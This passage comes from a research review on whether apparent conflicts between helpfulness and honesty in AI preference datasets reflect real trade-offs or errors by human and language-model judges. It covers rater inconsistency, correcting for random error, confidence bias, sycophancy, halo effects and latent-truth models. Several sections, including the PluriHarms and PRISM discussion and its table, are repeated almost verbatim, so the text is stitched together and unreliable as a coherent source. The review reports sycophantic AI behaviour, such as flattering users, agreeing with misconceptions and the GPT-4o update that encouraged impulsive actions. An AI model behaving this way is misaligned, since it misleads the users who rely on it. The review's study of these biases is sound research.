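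The similar items in PluriHarms came from seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. By their classification, about 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction they expected.

The three pairs they judged equivalent are a fairer test. In those pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points between the two versions, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Some of the difference arose because raters reacted to the wording in the same way, since the average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points. The other two pairs had almost identical averages.

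The strictest comparison in PRISM covers 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers sorted them into four types:

| Type of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion but must give a score | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
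| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the response or the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A model's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Each type calls for a different remedy. Non-attitudes contain no information, so Ghafouri and colleagues would discard them or give them less weight. Averaging could recover a constructed preference if the rater's attention shifts at random, but not if the layout or wording always draws attention to the same feature, because additional ratings would be influenced in the same way. Artifacts call for a better task or more careful raters. A non-attitude on honesty affects conflict rates in the same way as the ties described earlier, because the rater chooses at random and half of the choices go against the more helpful response.

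They measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random groups of that person's ratings. Then they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority vote. In their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, keeping only the more consistent raters changed 11.3% of verdicts, and the 18.6% figure appears to add the two counts.

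The changes also don't look like random error. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half shifts the verdicts in one direction, toward stricter. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily correct, because PluriHarms deliberately includes both benign and harmful prompts, and a careful rater might vary their scores within a theme and be classed as inconsistent by this measure.

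Neither dataset gives an error rate for judging honesty. PRISM's raters scored whole responses, and PluriHarms' raters scored how harmful prompts were. Judging whether a response overstates its evidence could be easier than scoring a greeting, because the rater has something to check, but it could also be harder, because the rater may not know enough to check it.

### How many labels are simply wrong?

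An older study took a different approach and compared people's labels with reward models.

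## How much apparent conflict can random judge error produce?

A judge who makes occasional random mistakes will report conflicts in pairs that have none. Suppose response A is both more helpful and more honest than response B. A judge who gets helpfulness right and honesty wrong records "A more helpful, B more honest", which looks like a trade-off. Mistakes can also hide a real conflict, but if real conflicts are rare, mistakes create far more conflicts than they hide, so random error raises the measured conflict rate.

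### From two error rates to a conflict rate

Let $e_1$ be the probability that the judge gets the direction of the helpfulness preference wrong, and $e_2$ the same for honesty. Assume for now that the two mistakes are independent. Two mistakes in the same pair reverse both preferences, so the criteria still agree if they agreed before. The relation between them changes only when the judge gets exactly one wrong, which happens with probability

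$$f = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$$

If $c$ is the true conflict rate, the observed rate $c'$ consists of real conflicts that survive the judging and agreements that the judge turned into conflicts:

$$c' = c(1-f) + (1-c)f$$

If a judge errs 10% of the time on each criterion, $f$ is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the judge would report an 18% conflict rate in a dataset with no real conflicts. UltraFeedback's conflict rate for helpfulness and honesty is 18.1%.

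Solving for $c$ gives the true rate that a known amount of error implies:

$$c = \frac{c' - f}{1 - 2f}$$

| Error rate on each criterion | Conflict rate from error alone | True rate if the observed rate is 18.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| 8% | 14.7% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| 12% | 21.1% | impossible |

Random judge error could therefore account for all of UltraFeedback's observed conflict rate. This isn't evidence that it does, because that rate is equally compatible with every row of the table except the last.

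The last row does put an upper limit on the error rate, though. If mistakes on the two criteria are independent, error alone can't produce more conflict than the dataset shows, so GPT-4's error rate can't have been above about 10% on both. In HelpSteer, which people scored, helpfulness conflicts with correctness in only 2.7% of pairs, so the limit is 1.4% on each. It's hard to believe that people get the direction wrong in only one comparison out of 70. More likely, their mistakes on the two criteria tend to occur together, as they would under a halo effect, and this keeps the conflict rate down.

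The formula also assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose the judge guesses on a fifth of the pairs and never errs on the rest. The average error rate is still 10%, but error produces a conflict rate of 10% instead of 18%, because the judge's honesty and helpfulness judgments are more often both wrong on the same pair, and so agree.

Ties, however, can raise the apparent conflict rate. If two responses are equally honest, a one-point error in one honesty score makes one of them look more honest. The pair is then counted, with an even chance of registering as a conflict. If 36% of the counted pairs were really tied on honesty, they would produce an 18% conflict rate even with perfect helpfulness scores and no real conflicts among the other pairs.

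### The same correction for correlations

Random error also weakens correlations. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904, and statisticians call his result the correction for attenuation:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of each score's variation that isn't random error.

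Published figures for HelpSteer2 allow a rough estimate of how much random judge error affects the correlation between ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.791 for agreement between raters on helpfulness. This measure corrects for chance agreement and penalises large gaps more than small ones, and it can serve as an estimate of a single rater's reliability. Each score in the dataset averages three raters, which cancels some of the error and raises the reliability to $3 \times 0.791 / (1 + 2 \times 0.791)$, or about 0.92. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.498 between helpfulness and coherence. If the coherence scores are just as reliable, the corrected correlation is 0.498 / 0.92 = 0.54, so random error lowers the correlation only slightly.

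But the coherence scores are probably less reliable than that, because the responses barely differ on coherence, averaging 3.63 out of 4. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulates a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72%. Changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved one common reliability coefficient between 0.01 and 0.68. If the reliability of the coherence scores were 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.73.

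The correction does not work for correctness, whose observed correlation with helpfulness is 0.943. Dividing by 0.92 gives 1.03, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. One possible reason is that raters' errors on the two criteria are correlated, which HelpSteer's very low conflict rate also suggests.

The published reliability also depends on which annotations and tasks were kept. When Wang and colleagues collected overall preferences for the same responses, agreement between raters was 0.489. Agreement rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar annotations for each task and dropped tasks where even those were far apart. HelpSteer2's scores went through similar selection.

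Under the normal model from the previous section, if two criteria were identical and the gap between two responses' scores had reliability $R$ on each, the criteria would still appear to conflict in $\arccos(R)/\pi$ of pairs. That is 18% of pairs at a reliability of 0.843 and 34% at 0.489. But the 0.489 figure measures agreement between different people, who disagree partly because they legitimately want different things, so 34% overestimates the conflict that random error alone would produce.

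### A test: ask the same judge again

Comparing a judge with itself avoids that problem. If a judge misreads a criterion with probability $e$ each time, its verdicts on two readings of the same pair differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. When both criteria have the same error rate, this is exactly $f$, so random error produces conflict at the same rate as the judge reverses itself on a single criterion. This holds even if errors are concentrated in difficult pairs, provided each pair is equally difficult on both criteria.

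If random error explained all of UltraFeedback's conflict between honesty and helpfulness, GPT-4 would therefore reverse its verdict on about 18% of these comparisons when it scored the answers again. Repeated scoring would also remove most of the conflict. Taking the majority verdict from three independent rounds would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and the conflict rate it produces from 18% to 5.4%. If the conflict rate stayed near 18% after three rounds, random error could not be the main explanation.

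### How consistent are people?

Few preference datasets ask a person to judge the same response twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close. In PRISM, people scored models' answers on a 100-point scale during conversations, and some exchanges came up more than once. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, some of which closely resemble each other.

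Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent when the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Both figures overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response text. In the other 71, the prompts were the same or nearly the same, but the responses differed and may have deserved different scores. In PluriHarms, the similar items came from seven pairs of prompts. PluriHarms classified one prompt as more harmful than the other in four of these pairs, and about 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction expected from that classification.

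The three pairs they judged equivalent are a fairer test. In those pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Some of this variation was a shared response to wording, since the average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points. The other two equivalent pairs had almost identical averages.

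The strictest comparison in PRISM covers 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers sorted them into four types:

| Type of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion but must give a score | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
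| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the response or the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A model's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The types matter because they need different remedies. Non-attitudes contain no information, so Ghafouri and colleagues would discard them or give them less weight. Averaging repeated ratings could recover a constructed preference if the rater's attention shifts at random, but not if the layout or wording always draws attention to the same feature. Artifacts require a better task or more careful raters. A non-attitude on honesty affects the conflict rate in the same way as the ties described earlier, because the rater in effect flips a coin and half of the flips go against the more helpful response.

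The sorting relied on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly have opinions about. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they based the classification partly on the type of content. A careless reader and a reader with no opinion can also give the same scores. More importantly for the formula, the researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many identical exchanges received similar scores.

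Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. In their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, removing the less consistent raters changed only 11.3% of verdicts, and the 18.6% figure appears to come from adding the two counts.

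The changes also don't look like random error. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the verdicts stricter. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily correct, though, because PluriHarms deliberately includes both benign and harmful prompts. A careful rater might therefore vary their scores within a theme and be classed as inconsistent by this measure.

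Neither dataset gives an error rate for honesty judgments. PRISM's raters scored each response as a whole, and PluriHarms' raters scored how harmful a prompt was. Judging whether a response overstates its evidence could be easier than scoring a greeting, because the rater has something to check, or harder, because the rater may not know enough to check it.

### How many labels are simply wrong?

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels in the Anthropic HH data with the preferences of eight highly ranked reward models. In 7.1% of pairs, no model agreed with the original worker's choice, and in another 18.7% only one to three did. These pairs make up about 26% of the dataset, and their share was higher for harmlessness (39%) than for helpfulness (21%).

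To find out why, the researchers had three people relabel 160 pairs and explain their choices. Unlike the original workers, they could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers then coded the causes in three groups of problem pairs:

| Cause | No reward model agrees with the label | Both responses are bad | New annotators often disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
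| Question depends on personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People apply different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses are harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both are false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

One worker made a clear mistake when comparing replies to a user who liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The worker preferred a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

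Clear mistakes dominate only where all the reward models rejected the label, which is 7.1% of the dataset. Even if 64% of those labels were mistakes, they would make up about 4.5% of all labels. Some mistakes must occur elsewhere too, but where the new annotators disagreed with each other, nearly all the coded causes were differences of taste, criteria or threshold. The 26% figure is therefore a poor estimate of random error. Using it for both criteria in the formula would give a conflict rate of 38% from error alone, whereas using 4.5% would give 8.6%.

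Yeh and colleagues used these findings to create a cleaned dataset called HH-Clean. They reversed the labels that all eight models rejected, removed the harmlessness pairs with low agreement, and kept the rest. GPT-4o then compared two versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 prompts, and the version trained on HH-Clean won or tied 77% of comparisons with the version trained on the original data. It also predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the version trained on the original data.

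These gains are partly circular, because the cleaning makes the labels more like the reward models' preferences and another language model then judges the result. If the reward models and GPT-4o both favour long or confident answers, removing correct human labels that go against that preference would look like an improvement. The accuracy figures also seem to come from each dataset's own test set, and a test set without the contested labels is easier. The researchers acknowledge that reward models may not match people's true preferences. The relabelling gives some independent support, since the new annotators' choices broadly matched the models', but it covered only 160 pairs.

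A follow-up, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), casts doubt on the idea that most of the labels reward models reject are wrong. It compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Removing the labels that most of six reward models rejected improved the trained model's average reward on all four. If most of those labels are mistakes, reversing them should also help. Reversal raised the reward on Anthropic HH from 6.00 to 7.01, though removal raised it to 7.29. On the other three datasets, reversal lowered the reward, including from 4.11 to 4.03 on UltraFeedback and from 6.51 to 5.46 on HelpSteer2. Many of the rejected labels outside Anthropic HH may therefore have been correct or too close to call. A reward model did the scoring here too, but a bias towards the six models' preferences should have favoured reversal, so it doesn't explain why reversal did worse.

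### How consistent are language-model judges?

Language models are much easier to retest. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely output, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1, where it samples more freely. If judges were equally inconsistent on honesty and helpfulness, random error would produce a conflict rate below 5% at temperature 0 and up to 30% at temperature 1.

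Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each comparison 50 times with two small OpenAI models at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while more than a quarter of the 29 tasks exceeded 20%. A majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50. The order of the responses varied at random, so some of the reversals came from a preference for a position. Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality, and the judges' own separate scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The responses in a pair therefore often differed little, and verdicts on ordinary pairs should be steadier.

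Judges can also contradict themselves without seeing the same pair twice. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles appeared in 4.9% of cases on average and 6.7% for the worst judge. With three responses and independent errors, the chance of a cycle is $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the error rate, so 4.9% would imply an error rate of about 5% and a conflict rate of 9.8% from error alone. With more responses per prompt, cycles have more chances to occur, so the same figure would imply a lower error rate.

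*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates label errors with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability. Cleanlab flagged 6.1% of UltraFeedback's labels and 3.6% of HelpSteer's. Correcting for a 6.1% error rate on each criterion would lower UltraFeedback's conflict rate for honesty from 18.1% to 8.6%. But the labels are for single responses, not comparisons on honesty, and improbable labels aren't always wrong. Cleanlab flagged 39% of Anthropic HH, far more than the share Yeh and colleagues found to be clear mistakes. For HelpSteer, independent errors of 3.6% alone would produce a conflict rate of 6.9% between helpfulness and correctness, well above the 2.7% in the data.

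These measurements come from different judges and tasks, so they give only a rough range for UltraFeedback. If GPT-4 reversed itself in 5% of comparisons, the true conflict rate would be about 14.6%. The error rate from the cycles gives 10.3%, and Cleanlab's gives 8.6%. By these estimates, random error accounts for between a fifth and a half of the apparent conflict, or less if GPT-4's mistakes on the two criteria tend to coincide. Scoring the same answers a second time would give far better evidence.

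Repeating a judgment exposes only the mistakes that vary between runs. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges at temperature 0, including leading models from early 2026. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet it chose the response in one position 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong, it was wrong on 36% of items, compared with 4% for the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The error formula also applies to repeatable mistakes, because a repeatable mistake about honesty still creates a false conflict when the judge gets helpfulness right.

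Asking other models may not reveal it either. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), six language models voted on HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up content, and the majority was wrong 19% of the time. A judge that made errors at that rate on honesty and made none on helpfulness would produce more conflict than UltraFeedback contains. Either GPT-4 had an easier task, or its mistakes about honesty carried over into its helpfulness scores.

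Some judges also err almost entirely in one direction. When Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against a list of required points, it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and overlooked only 0.1% of those that were present. Averaging such a judge's repeated verdicts would probably produce scores that are just as lenient.

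## Which errors do judges share?

A second opinion corrects a judge's mistake only if the second judge doesn't make the same one. When most judges share a mistake, adding more of them to a majority vote makes the wrong result more likely. Suppose response B is better than response A, but 60% of judges pick A because it sounds more convincing. A single judge then picks A 60% of the time, a majority of three judges picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 judges picks it 98% of the time.

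Averaging scores has a similar limit. If each judge's error has variance $s^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $q$, the average of $n$ judges has error variance

$$s^2\left(q + \frac{1-q}{n}\right)$$

With $q = 0.5$, three judges remove a third of the variance, and a thousand judges remove only half.

Language models used as judges seem to share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines 84 verdicts in which a model called Jev confidently disagreed with the human label. Jev works differently from a chat model because it only returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Yet when three language models judged the same items, 96.0% of their verdicts matched Jev's, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Combining the judges into a jury never clearly beat the best single judge. Some of these shared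 errors may be defensible, though. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other.

A shared error can create a conflict or hide one, depending on which scores it affects. Suppose A's confident tone earns it two undeserved points:

| True scores, A and B | Where the two points go | Recorded scores, A and B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
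| (3, 2) and (4, 3) | Helpfulness only | (5, 2) and (4, 3) | Creates a false conflict |
| (3, 2) and (4, 3) | Both criteria | (5, 4) and (4, 3) | No conflict, but the wrong winner on both |
| (3, 2) and (2, 3) | Both criteria | (5, 4) and (2, 3) | Hides a real conflict |

*Helpfulness comes first in each bracket.*

### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how tone affects people's judgement of facts. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality. The researchers then checked a subset for errors themselves:

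| Style instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though the crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' percentages fit samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per style (24.6% is 14 out of 57, for example), so assertive answers may not contain more errors than the others. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But small samples can't explain a gap as wide as 2.2% to 24.6%.

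Quality ratings rose with assertiveness too, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may sound more assertive. If a dataset's accuracy and quality scores both came from these crowdworkers, assertive answers would tend to win on both, and few pairs would show a conflict. If the accuracy scores came from the researchers instead, more of the same pairs would. The number of real conflicts would depend on how many of the assertive answers deserved their quality ratings.

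Reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. A judge who scores honesty correctly but favors confident answers when scoring helpfulness will report a trade-off where the hedged answer is better on both.

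This bias is fairly easy to correct. The researchers found a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to hedging, and removing that direction reduced the penalty without significantly reducing accuracy on a general test.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origins in human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then fitted a model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred, and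 no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

They also tested persuasion directly, with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated the misconception, one response agreed with it convincingly, and another corrected it and explained the error. The agreeing response was the one that an earlier preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so it was far more polished than a typical sycophantic answer. Crowdworkers without internet access usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant of the time, scored the agreeing response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

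More recent work suggests that people's bias towards agreement is smaller and less uniform than these results imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

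| | Anthropic HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*In percentage points.*

A preference for agreeing with the user counts as a conflict between honesty and helpfulness only when the user's claim is invalid, since agreeing with a valid claim is both honest and helpful. Preferences for agreeing with invalid claims differ sharply between the datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using chatbots on an open website, while Community Alignment asks annotators in five countries to compare responses for a study of diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently in these roles. But the measured gaps don't control for other features of the responses, so some of the preferred responses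 may have won for unrelated reasons.

Language-model judges may be more biased towards agreement than people are. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy, and had a model rewrite the answers to be more sycophantic. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now superseded, preferred it about 75–85% of the time. This bias would matter more for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the scores, than for datasets with human judges.

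The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also favored answers that users suggested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. The correction that worked for hedging didn't work here because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

A sycophantic assistant isn't good evidence that its judges preferred sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects is largely absent from base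 models, which have only learned to continue text, but present in every model with further training. The two results are compatible because developers usually train a base model to imitate example answers before they use any preference data. Sharma and colleagues also saw sycophancy before preference training, but pointed out that a reward model that strongly penalised it should have trained it out.

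Even a small bias in the labels can have a large effect once a developer selects for high rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect, including when a system draws several answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose one answer in ten flatters the user, the reward model gives flattery a tiny bonus, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The system will then return a flattering answer whenever it draws at least one, which happens $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, of the time with 16 draws.

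### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable responses. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report how the model would have behaved without the thumbs ratings.

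The checks before release had much the same weakness. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. A larger trial would have estimated users' approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have revealed a fault that made them approve.

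### The halo effect

The opposite problem is a halo effect, which hides conflicts by making a judge's scores on different criteria more alike. Hosking and colleagues found one by accident when, as an attention check, they sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The swap didn't make the answer any less accurate, and the instructions asked workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The workers still marked these answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction. In a preference dataset, an answer that irritates a judge for one reason could likewise lose on every criterion.

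The most thorough audit of halo effects in language-model judges is Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, then had 12 models score 977 student essays in Portuguese on the five competencies of a Brazilian school exam. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli then measured how strongly the differences between a judge's actual and predicted scores correlated across competencies. This correlation, called residual halo, would be high if the judge's impression of an essay raised or lowered all five scores together.

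| Comparison | Language-model judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: different essays and rubrics | mean 0.264, range 0.15–0.49 | pooled baseline 0.148, range 0.00–0.26 |
| Follow-up: same English essays and criteria, first set | median 0.19, range 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Follow-up: same English essays and criteria, second set | median 0.37, range 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

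In the planned comparison, language models appeared to have a stronger halo effect than people. But the human baseline came from English essays scored with a different rubric, and when the models scored those same essays on the same criteria, the result reversed. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the follow-up came after the first result was known. The human raters' figures also rose substantially when the statistical model included the language-model judges, so the 0.264 figure doesn't carry over to other settings.

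If a halo effect hides half of all conflicts, the 18% rate for honesty and helpfulness in UltraFeedback means that the true rate is 36%. That would take a very strong halo. Suppose a judge's overall impression contributes a share $h$ of the variation in each score gap, and is unrelated to the true differences between the responses. Then the correlation between the two gaps is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = h + (1-h)\,\rho_{\text{true}}$$

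Under the normal model used earlier, an 18% conflict rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, and a 36% rate to 0.43. Lowering a true rate of 36% to an observed 18% would require $h = 0.73$, meaning that nearly three-quarters of the variation came from the overall impression. With $h = 0.264$, an observed rate of 18% would imply a true rate of only 21%.

The audit's figure isn't a direct estimate of $h$, however, and it could be too low. The statistical model can only detect impressions that differ between judges. If all 12 judges were impressed by the same feature of an essay, such as fluent prose, the model would count this as part of the essay's quality, even though a shared impression would hide conflicts just as well as impressions that differ.

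Sunkavalli also tested having a judge score each competency in a separate call, which roughly halved the median residual halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, across six cheap models. In a preference dataset, separate calls might raise the conflict rate by uncovering hidden conflicts. They would also make the judge's random mistakes on the two criteria less likely to coincide, which creates false conflicts. Researchers would need to score each criterion several times to tell the real conflicts from the false ones.

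### Mistake or preference?

Calling these biases errors assumes that the judges don't want what they choose. Someone who prefers an encouraging answer may know that it is too optimistic and like it anyway. If the label is supposed to record what people like, it is correct, and the conflict with honesty is real. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that researchers studying sycophancy don't evaluate how people perceive the responses, so they often can't rule out that people knowingly prefer the sycophantic ones.

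The objection fails where the judge is answering a factual question. When Hosking's crowdworkers marked an answer with factual errors as free of them, they were making a mistake, not expressing a taste for assertive prose. Taste also doesn't explain the misconception test well, because the users held the misconceptions and the crowdworkers had no belief of their own for the response to flatter. The crowdworkers also did worse on harder misconceptions, as we would expect if they couldn't tell which response was right.

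The case for a real conflict is stronger for moral and personal questions, where a judge could know everything relevant and still prefer support to criticism. The Chatbot Arena voters who favoured agreement with invalid moral claims were often judging answers to their own messages, so they may have been choosing what they wanted to hear. The grader also decided which moral claims were "invalid", and a voter might reasonably disagree.

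People may also want different things at different times. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who enjoys praise for a business plan today may resent it after losing money. The thumbs-up would then be a poor guide to what they wanted from the assistant, even though it accurately recorded how they felt at the time.

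The most direct test is to ask judges for a preference, show them the facts, and ask again. Suppose 70 of 100 people find the confident magnesium answer (A) more helpful than the alternative (B), but only 40 still do after reading the trial results. The 30 who switched were relying on a false belief, and correcting it gives B a 60–40 majority. Since B is also more honest, the merged label no longer shows a conflict. But the 40 who still prefer A while accepting that B is more honest do see a trade-off, and more information won't remove it. Neither Hosking's nor Sharma's team asked its crowdworkers again after showing them the facts. A study that does this will need a comparison group that answers twice without seeing the facts, because some people change their answers anyway. It should also avoid telling judges which response is "correct", since some would switch just to comply.

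## Can latent-truth models separate judge error from real conflict?

Few datasets come with an outside check on the facts, so researchers usually have to infer which labels are wrong from the labels themselves. A latent-truth model assumes that each pair of responses has one correct but unobserved label, and estimates those labels and each judge's reliability together. If at least three judges label each pair, the model can correct for random error and for halo effects that differ from judge to judge. It can't distinguish a mistake that most judges share from the truth, and it treats judges with minority standards as unreliable.

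### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known of these models comes from medicine. When several doctors take the same patient's history, their records differ, and there is no correct record to check them against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the true answers. The method alternates between using the doctors' estimated error rates to work out the likely answers and using those answers to re-estimate the error rates, until the results stop changing.

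In the model, each item belongs to a hidden class $k$, and the prevalence $\pi_k$ is the share of items in that class. Each judge $j$ has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that the judge gives label $l$ to an item of true class $k$. The matrix can describe a bias as well as a general error rate. For example, a judge might recognise the more honest response 95% of the time when it is longer, but only 60% of the time when it is shorter.

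If $y_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s label for item $i$, the probability of all the labels in the dataset is

$$P(\text{labels}) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

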